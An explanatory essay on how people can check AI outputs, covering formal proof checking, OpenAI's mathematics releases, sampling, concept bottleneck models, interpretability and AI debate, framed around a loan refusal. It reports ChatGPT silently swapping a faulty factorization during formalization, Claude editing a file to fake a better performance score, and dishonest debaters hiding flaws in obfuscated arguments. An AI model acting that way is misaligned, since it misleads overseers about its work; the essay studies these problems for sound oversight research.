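In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps needed a fifth colour and considered one with as few regions as possible. That map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. They used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that, whichever arrangement it contained, some smaller map would also need five colours. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

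The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether this was a proof. Mathematicians normally accept a proof because they can survey it, which means reading it through and seeing that every step holds. Nobody had done this for the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that calling the result a theorem changes the meaning of "proof" to include something like experimental evidence. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not what makes it one. If Teller is right, a better way of checking the computer's part would answer Tymoczko's objection.

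A proof checker can verify a proof without relying on a model's opinion. In a formal proof, every line is either an agreed starting point, called an axiom, or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For instance, one rule allows "Q" to follow from "P" and "if P, then Q". To check line four million, the program finds the earlier lines that it cites and compares the symbols. It needs no information about what the proof means, and each comparison is simple however long the proof is. The software that searches for the proof can be enormous and unreliable, because the checker will reject any line that doesn't follow. The core of HOL Light, one such checker, is only a few hundred lines of code, so experts can read all of it even if they could never read the proof.

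Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Tymoczko's point still partly holds, since confidence in the result depends on a machine having worked properly. But anyone can check the proof again on another machine, or with a checker that someone else wrote.

The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large amount of code and data. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify the computer calculations. Hales then led a team that finished a formal, computer-checked proof in 2014. Anyone relying on the result now has to read the formal statement and its definitions and trust the checker, but does not have to work through the text and code.

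### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts about 372 open problems. An unreleased AI model produced most of the work. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker, and that more would follow. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and says some of the results without a Lean proof may be flawed.

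This was a lower standard than OpenAI had set itself two months earlier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that all ten results OpenAI released on 1 August had a formal proof. OpenAI also took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof or correct a statement. It is unclear who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

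Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were further errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that most of the results will turn out to be right or repairable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

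*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI reviewing system that found significant mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. It is unclear how many of the 11 belonged to the October release. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error that broke a repaired proof after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing wrong with it.

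OSVerify is also an AI system, so if it finds no fault with a manuscript, that is only another model's opinion. A mistake it reports is more useful, because an expert can check the line in question. A lender could use an AI judge the same way, having its staff check every error the judge reports and giving its approvals much less weight.

A Lean proof doesn't make a manuscript any easier to understand. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it dismissed at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. Readers have little reason to accept or reject that verdict.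 A formal proof could settle whether such a result is true, but the colleague might still not understand why it is true.

### Proving something other than what was meant

Lean checks the formal proof, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

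They found similar discrepancies in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its content and its proof.

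Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But a mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate in a new paper would be relying on a result that Lean never checked. The sign error spread to two other manuscripts in a similar way.

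Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. That limit does not prevent a person from checking a particular translation.

The most important thing for a person to check is the formal statement of the theorem, because a flawless proof of a wrong statement establishes the wrong thing. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that the lender's model ignores age for everyone over 18, but types 180. If the lender's records allow no age above 120, the proof will succeed whatever the model does, because the statement covers nobody.

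Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind quite often. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took ten months to write 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Each theorem was the main result of a paper in a leading journal, and the team reviewed every statement in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team confirmed and fixed before publication. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed, though usually for a trivial reason. One theorem gave an upper limit that included the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the limit, but the number it is supposed to limit is positive.

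Maintainers of a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had accepted 511 such corrections by October 2026. Browning and colleagues also had to leave out most of the 207 papers the journal published in the period. They formalised none of the 74 whose statements looked hardest, because Lean's library still lacks the definitions that many fields need.

### Why "this refusal was fair" is hard to specify

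A specification is a precise statement of the conditions a correct output must satisfy. The lender could write useful specifications for parts of its model's behaviour. For example, an analyst might prove that a higher income never lowers the score, or that changing only the applicant's recorded sex never affects it. Such a proof would cover every possible application, including ones no tester would think to try. It may be feasible for a small scoring model, but is likely to be much harder for a large neural network.

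"This refusal was fair" is a different kind of claim because it depends partly on facts outside the file. A proof checker would confirm that the lender should refuse the applicant, given the premises that she defaulted in 2023 and that the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a recent default. It would confirm this even if the default belonged to another woman with the same name.

The word "fair" also has several precise definitions that can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two towns, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. If fairness means lending to everyone who would repay, a model that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those people, and the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. If fairness means equal approval rates, the lender might approve 700 people from each town. It would then refuse at least 100 people in the first town who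 would have repaid, and lend to at least 100 in the second who would not. Both definitions are easy to write in Lean, but the checker cannot determine which one the lender should use.

Whichever definition the lender chooses, it describes how the lender treats groups, but the applicant wants to know about her own refusal. She may have missed a payment because she was in hospital. The lender can add an exception for hospital stays, but the next applicant may have missed a payment because her employer's payroll system failed. A list of exceptions written in advance will always leave some out, which is one reason to have an officer who can consider the case.

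Li and colleagues observe that formal verification takes its specification as given. A proof checker cannot judge whether the specification expresses the lender's goals, so someone with the authority to set those goals still has to. That may be easier than checking thousands of decisions, since a specification can be short and people can take weeks to debate it.

### Planted errors and random samples

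When the lender cannot prove that its decisions are right, it can estimate how often they are wrong. One method is to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary work, such as old files with a digit missing from the applicant's income. If the people or AI judges checking the files cannot tell which ones were planted, the lender learns what share of such errors they catch.

Planted errors show how well the checking works, but not how many real errors there are. For that, the lender can draw decisions at random and have people check each one thoroughly. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be

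0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be smaller still. So either fewer than about 1% of the decisions are wrong, or the lender has had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n decisions, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Decisions checked, with no error found | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Work at twelve minutes each |
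|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 200 hours |

The same 300 files are enough whether the lender made 10,000 decisions or ten million, so sampling handles large volumes well. If the reviewers had found one error among the 300, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

The sample must be random. If the lender drew it only from decisions that the AI judge had approved, it would learn nothing about the others. An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 3% of applicants are seasonal workers, a sample of 300 will include about nine of them, and finding no errors in those nine files is compatible with an error rate of up to 28% for the group. The lender would have to sample seasonal workers separately to learn much about them. It would also need a new sample whenever it changed the model.

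The calculation also assumes that the reviewers can recognise an error. Suppose they notice only 30% of errors, like the officer who caught six of the 20 planted mistakes. A clean sample of 300 then shows that errors they would notice affect fewer than 1% of decisions, so the full error rate could be as high as 3.3%. If the true catch rate were 12%, which that small test could not rule out, the error rate could be about 8%. If the reviewers never recognise a certain kind of error, a clean sample of any size is no evidence that it is absent.

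The lender can improve the catch rate by giving reviewers more time than an officer has and letting them look beyond the file. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report that the Australian government published with an invented quotation from a court judgment. The mistake became known only after a university researcher alerted the press. Like an invented bibliography entry, the quotation would have been hard to catch by rereading the document alone. Reviewers should also reach their own conclusion before they see the model's reasons or the judge's green tick. Otherwise the sample may partly measure how persuasive the models are.

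Mathematicians could not easily apply this method to OpenAI's manuscripts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. For some problems, only a handful of people may be able to recognise an error.

### Waiting to see who repays

When reviewers cannot tell whether a prediction is right, the lender may be able to wait for the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, without trying to explain the system's internals. A lender can do this by tracking which borrowers default, without judging whether individual decisions looked sensible. Suppose the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of defaulting. If about 50 default, the estimate was accurate for the group.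 If 120 default, it was much too low.

Outcomes are better for validation than for verification. A default by one of the 1,000 does not show that the loan was a mistake, because the model predicted that some would default. The results also come late. By the time a five-year loan ends, the lender has probably replaced the model, and the economy may have changed. The lender's decision can also affect the outcome the model predicted. If the lender charges a borrower more interest because the model rates her as risky, the higher payments may cause her to default.

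The most serious problem is that the lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves. Suppose the model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. The 95% repayment rate is high, but it does not show how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. If only 30 would have, the model is very good at its job, but if 240 would have, it has turned away many creditworthy people. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so studying them more closely cannot show which is true.

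Refused applicants sometimes borrow from another lender, and a credit agency may know whether they repaid. Those records help a little, but the other lender did not choose these applicants at random. It may have known something in their favour, so they are probably better risks than applicants whom every lender refused.

Suppose the lender tries to find out by approving a random 100 of the 300, and 60 of them repay. It can then estimate that about 60% of the whole refused group would have repaid, give or take about ten percentage points. At $9,000 a loan, the 40 defaults could cost up to $360,000. They would also leave the borrowers with debts they couldn't pay and worse credit records. The lender might reduce the harm by including only people who narrowly missed the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about the rest. In other fields such an experiment may be unacceptable. For example,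 a hospital could hardly withhold treatment at random from patients its model had classed as urgent.

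## Abstractions and smaller steps that a person can judge

Random samples and repayment records can show how the lender's model performs over thousands of loans, but the officer still has twelve minutes to review one refusal. The lender can make that review easier by describing the decision in fewer, better-chosen units, or by splitting the argument for it into small steps and asking the officer to judge only one of them.

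Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, call these methods chunking and segmentation. Their example of chunking is speed, which relates three variables because it is distance divided by time. A speedometer shows speed as the position of one pointer on a dial, which is enough for a driver to see whether she is over the limit. But the dial does not show how speed depends on distance and time, so she cannot work out from it alone how many minutes she would save by driving faster.

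An abstraction is a description that replaces many details with fewer units and keeps what matters for a stated purpose. A speedometer reading, for example, is a good abstraction for obeying the speed limit but a poor one for planning a journey. An abstraction used for oversight should have few units, which the overseer should already understand. It should also represent the system faithfully and let the overseer get to the underlying details.

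About four units is a sensible target for how many the officer must relate at once, but the units' familiarity matters too. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Giving a combination of units a new name does not make it familiar, which may be why named concepts slowed Lage's participants.

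An abstraction can be easy to read without being faithful. A speedometer that shows 50 when the car is going 60 is as easy to read as an accurate one. If the loan officer's screen shows "debt burden", the figure should rise when the applicant's debts rise and stay the same when only her postcode changes.

The officer should also be able to open "debt burden" and find the card balances, other loans and income behind it. But people may not look at these details. Andrews and colleagues assume that people use the simplest representation that works, and build a more complex one only when it proves inadequate. If so, the officer will open the details only when a summary looks odd, and may miss a wrong summary that looks normal.

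### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can build an abstraction into the model itself. In a concept bottleneck model, every decision passes through a short list of named concepts. The lender's version might work like this:

1. A neural network reads the applicant's 200 inputs.
2. It gives her a score from 0 to 1 on each of four concepts.
3. A simple formula turns the four scores into a credit score, without using the 200 inputs again.

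Suppose that everyone starts with 700 points and needs 560 for approval.

| Concept | Applicant's score | Points for a score of 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts for her income | 0.9 | −120 | −108 |
| Recent default | 1.0 | −150 | −150 |
| Short credit history | 0.2 | −60 | −12 |
| Steady income | 0.8 | +50 | +40 |

The formula gives her 470, and the lender refuses her. The officer phones the bank, learns that the default belongs to another woman with the same name, and changes that score to 0. The formula now gives 620, which is high enough for approval. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

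The officer still cannot follow how the network turned 200 inputs into four scores. But the officer can use the file to answer "are her debts heavy for her income?", which is a much easier question than "is she a bad risk?"

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this helps people decide. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts. Participants judged ten items each, without learning whether their answers were correct. The model got eight of the ten right.

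| Help that people received | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's decision | 81% | 79% |
| The decision and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The decision and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Neither study found that showing people the concepts along with the decision made a statistically significant difference overall. The concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right about 68% of these emails, while people who saw only the decision were right about 55%.

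About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who did change them were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the decision, and the difference was only just statistically significant. They may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out people who never changed the concepts made no difference in the email study.

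They conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when people find the task difficult, can easily tell whether a concept applies, and use the controls. A loan officer probably finds the task difficult enough. But "steady income", like "time pressure", is harder to judge than a striped chest, because two officers could reasonably disagree about whether a seasonal worker has it.

### What a concept's name may hide

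The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a score can contain information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two applicants have identical debts and incomes, but the network scores one 0.9 for heavy debts and the other 0.7 because they live in different postcodes. The officer sees "heavy debts" for both applicants and agrees. But the difference of 0.2 is worth 24 points, which could determine whether an applicant gets her loan.

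*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. In training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score will then change the recommendation in a way unrelated to how aggressive the tumour is.

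Nobody has to intend this. Developers often train both parts of the model together to minimise

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the decisions),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If hiding a little extra information in a concept score improves the decisions, training will favour it. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that training often failed when λ was too high. Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding every score to 0 or 1, so that the formula receives only a yes or a no.

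To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare the network's score for a concept with the concept's true value. Their measure for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

Here y is the outcome the model predicts, such as whether a borrower repays, and H(y) is the uncertainty about it. I(cᵢ, y) is how much knowing the concept's true value reduces that uncertainty, and I(ĉᵢ, y) is how much knowing the network's score for the concept reduces it. If knowing whether a borrower's debts are actually heavy removed 10% of the uncertainty about repayment, and knowing the network's score for heavy debts removed 18%, the leakage would be 0.08.

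Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal the problem. In one test on artificial data, two models each predicted both the concepts and the final decisions with about 99% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, as a perfectly informed overseer would. One model did as well as a formula trained on the true values, but the other fell 30 percentage points short because it had relied on leaked information.

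A low leakage score is not always reassuring either, because a model's concepts can be pure and still play no part in its decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, each from a single training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.05, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

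### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model often needs some leakage to be useful, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles will do badly if its list omits "scales". In a bird-identification test with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model that also had 500 unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time and identified the named concepts almost as accurately.

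Espinosa Zarlenga would allow leakage if the extra information makes up for what the named concepts lack and correcting a concept still has the effect that its name implies. To encourage this, he trained the model to answer correctly when given the true value of every concept. Its accuracy then rose as people supplied more true values, which does not happen with every leaky model. For each species, the five units that counted most in his model included an average of 4.3 of the five that counted most in the model without leakage. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared an average of 4.5.

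This is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage. It is weaker evidence that they can understand the model, because 500 unnamed units can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. He replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But if the formula receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully explain its output. The model may misidentify the bird because the concepts are a poor guide, but the explanation of its prediction is still complete.

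The distinction matters for the applicant because the law may entitle her to know what the lender actually applied. A lender that needs the extra accuracy could keep its unnamed units separate and show the officer their total effect, for example as "other factors: −35 points". The officer would then know when unnamed units had decided the case. But this would not reveal information hidden inside the named scores, and an applicant would find it hard to contest "other factors".

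### Can people name the units inside a large model?

Most large language models have no built-in list of concepts. Overseeing one might still be possible if it has formed its own units that people can name. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become a less dependable record, which makes finding such units more important.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026, presents a method for finding them called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

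J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The fraction measures how a small change in the model's internal activity h, at layer ℓ and position t in the text, alters its final activity at the same position or a later one, t′. E means the researchers averaged this over many positions and 1,000 texts. The model turns its final activity into a score for every word it might produce. Applying J_ℓ to an earlier layer's activity lets researchers score words in the same way, which gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

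These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking its model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Since these replacements changed the answers, the patterns were part of how the model reached them.

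So large models do contain some units that people can name, but the lens reveals only a small part of what happens inside them. According to Anthropic, the patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but Claude still wrote fluently, judged the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting loan applications into good and bad risks may be more like judging sentiment than like multi-step reasoning. If so, the lens might show little of what led the model to reject an application.

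The lens also finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and no such word exists for a combination of postcode and time of application. The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. They also say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately.

Someone also has to interpret the words. When Claude edited a file to fake a better performance score, the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflected an intention to make the false data look plausible, which fits the case but is still an interpretation. A few dozen words are also far more than an officer can relate at once, and the lens doesn't show how they are related.

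### Judging one step of an argument

The lender's other option is segmentation, which means splitting the reasoning into smaller steps. Andrews and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its hardest step, not by the total amount of thinking it takes. On that view, a person could judge a very long argument if every step were easy, but it might take months. A program can check a formal proof instead, but only for claims that someone can state precisely. For other claims, somebody has to choose which steps a person should look at.

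In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AI models choose which step a person judges by arguing against each other. Suppose one model defends the loan refusal because the applicant cannot afford the repayments, she defaulted in 2023, and the lender's policy excludes anyone with a recent default. The other model disputes only the 2023 default. The first model cites the credit record, and its opponent replies that the record gives a different date of birth. The loan officer has to compare two dates and can ignore the rest of the file.

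Training rewards whichever model the judge favours. The hope is that a false argument will contain a weak step, and that a model trained to win will point to it. Irving and colleagues proved a version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to include many problems that no one could solve or check quickly alone.

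Real debaters, like AI judges, may share a blind spot, and their debate adds no new facts about the applicant. The officer must also judge whether the claims together justify the decision, because a model could defend three true claims that do not justify a refusal.

### Flaws that exist but that nobody can find

*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more fundamental difficulty. In a debate between two models, a dishonest model may be able to produce a long argument with a flaw that neither model can locate.

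Suppose a model claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, so the claim about at least one range must be false. But if the number is the product of two very large primes, no known method can find such a range in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent can only guess which range to challenge and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor, so the judge will accept the false claim that the number is prime.

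Here the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but most questions have no such test. A judge could also reject every argument too long to check, but honest models sometimes need them too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a protocol that does not require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the prime number example, the estimator could give every range a small chance of containing a divisor. The prover could not show that these estimates were wrong unless it knew where the divisors were.

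They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under an assumption of stability. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be true is very unstable. If each step is 99.9% likely and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

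An argument is more stable if it has several sufficient grounds. For example, if the applicant's debts alone exceed the policy's limit, the refusal stands regardless of whose default it is. The protocol counters obfuscation when the argument is stable, but it is unclear how many true conclusions have stable arguments. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it does not show how well a hurried officer would judge the final step.

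### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Researchers have also tried training a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model earned rewards in some rounds for convincing the small model with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with incorrect ones. The small model had to keep improving to avoid being fooled.

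People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging solutions from the model trained to be helpful, even though only a small AI model had checked its solutions during training. They became less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained to deceive. Training a model only to get the right answer also made its solutions harder for people to check, so developers cannot assume that a more capable model will be easier to oversee.

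This is encouraging, but the method needs problems with known answers, and the lender doesn't have those for most of the applicants it refused. If the lender rewarded its explanation model for convincing a small judge model without knowing which explanations were true, the explanation model might produce clear, persuasive paragraphs about the wrong factors.

### Who certifies the units?

People have to label many examples before a network can learn what "steady income" means. This is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to label the examples instead. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested the results.

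In one test, models classified photographs of celebrities by gender, using 39 concepts such as eyeglasses and hair colour. All the models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the final task, so someone who looked only at the final answers would have noticed nothing wrong. But on a measure of how well they recognised the concepts, the model trained on human labels scored 0.75, while the four that relied on AI scored between 0.32 and 0.51. Leakage, also measured from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for the model with human labels and ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for the others.

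The results varied by task. One AI system labelled the features of birds very well, and the bird models that relied on AI leaked very little. Debole and colleagues did not test the largest AI models available at the time, and current ones may well produce better labels. But if a similar model approved the labels, that would not show they are good, because both models might exclude seasonal work from "steady income", a meaning the officer would not expect.

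The lender can test part of this without relying on a model's opinion. A program could raise the card balances in 1,000 old files and check that the score for heavy debts rises. It could also change only the postcodes and check that that score stays the same. Finally, it could change each concept score directly and check that the credit score moves by the stated number of points. This last test would catch a model whose credit scores don't depend on its concept scores.

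These tests show what affects a score, but not whether the score is named accurately. To check this, the lender could have several officers independently judge whether each of 200 applicants has a steady income, before they see the network's scores. If the officers mostly agree, the lender can compare their answers with the network's. If they don't, the concept has no clear true value to compare the scores with, so the lender can't measure leakage either. It would then need to define "steady income" more precisely. If it let a language model settle the disagreements instead, the officer would again be relying on a model's unchecked opinion.

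## Complexity budgets

The lender could decline to use a complicated model instead of explaining it or splitting up its reasoning. A complexity budget is a limit, set in advance, on how complex a system, an explanation or a reviewer's task may be. It needs four parts: the thing it limits, a measure, a figure, and a consequence for exceeding the figure. The rule "A scoring model may use at most five inputs, and the credit committee must justify any exception in writing" has all four, while "Our scoring models should be simple" has only the first.

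The effect of a limit depends on what the lender applies it to. If the lender allows only four reasons in a refusal letter but lets the model use 200 inputs, the letter may have to leave out much of what decided the case. If it limits the model instead, a short explanation can be complete. Requiring at least twelve minutes per review limits how many decisions the lender can claim a person has checked, but it doesn't change the model or the letter.

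### Who has set a figure

The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a credit agency that gives someone their credit score to list up to four key factors that lowered it. The number of recent enquiries about the person's credit doesn't count towards the limit, so some people receive five. The statute defines key factors as all the relevant reasons, in order of importance, so if twelve things lowered a score, the agency can list only the four most important.

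The CFPB recommends the same figure for refusal letters, and doesn't raise it when a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement.

No regulator appears to have set a limit on how complex a decision model may be. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, but crossing it brings extra duties, not a ban. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. A bank's explanation model and AI judge would probably fall outside the revised guidance.

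Laws that require oversight also contain little about how much an overseer can handle. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest criticizes them for requiring an overseer to be present while assuming that person has the mental capacity to oversee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the same criticism of governance frameworks, which list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they can do it at each decision.

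Researchers have proposed limits without choosing figures. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, suggest that a regulator could set a maximum complexity score for loan algorithms, calculated for people with a high school education. Rao wants regulators to state both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, with less error allowed where the risks are higher. An inspector could not use Rao's own measure of complexity, because there is no general way to compute it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but neither company has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

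### Two ways to write the limit

Let E(f) be the number of mistakes that a model f makes per 1,000 decisions, and let C(f) be its complexity, measured here by its number of inputs. A developer can impose a hard cap of k inputs:

minimise E(f) subject to C(f) ≤ k.

Or the developer can charge a price λ for each input:

minimise E(f) + λC(f).

Suppose the lender has four models to choose from. The last three columns give the total for different prices.

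| Inputs | Mistakes per 1,000 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 96 | 93 | 90.03 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 70.05 |
| 12 | 62 | 86 | 74 | 62.12 |
| 200 | 60 | 460 | 260 | 62.00 |

With a cap of five inputs, the lender must choose the five-input model. If complexity is instead penalized at a rate λ, the lender chooses five inputs at λ = 2, twelve at λ = 1 and all 200 at λ = 0.01. A penalty helps a developer see how much extra complexity improves the model, but it does not limit the model's size. A regulator who wanted officers to be able to read the model would need the cap.

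A developer still has to decide where to use the allowed complexity. Rao recommends more detail where a system's output changes quickly and less where it barely changes. The lender might use narrow income bands around the level at which repayments become unaffordable, and a single band for everyone who earns far more.

### A points score with five items

A points score is about the simplest model a lender could use. In this invented example, an applicant needs 8 points out of 12.

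| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No default in the last three years | 4 | 0 |
| Debt repayments, including this loan, under 35% of income | 3 | 3 |
| At least two years in the same job | 2 | 2 |
| Card balances under half of the limit | 2 | 0 |
| At least three years of credit history | 1 | 1 |

She has 6 points, so the lender refuses her. The officer can check the total in a few seconds and spend the rest of the twelve minutes checking whether the five facts are true. If the default belongs to another woman, her total rises to 10 and she gets the loan. Paying down her cards would bring her to exactly 8 points, which would also be enough. The applicant can see both of these routes, whereas earlier the lender could choose which to mention in its letter.

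The score also makes it easy to choose the reasons for a refusal. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. If those people average 3.5 points for defaults and 1.2 for card balances, and she scores zero on both, she falls short by 3.5 and 1.2, so the lender lists the default first.

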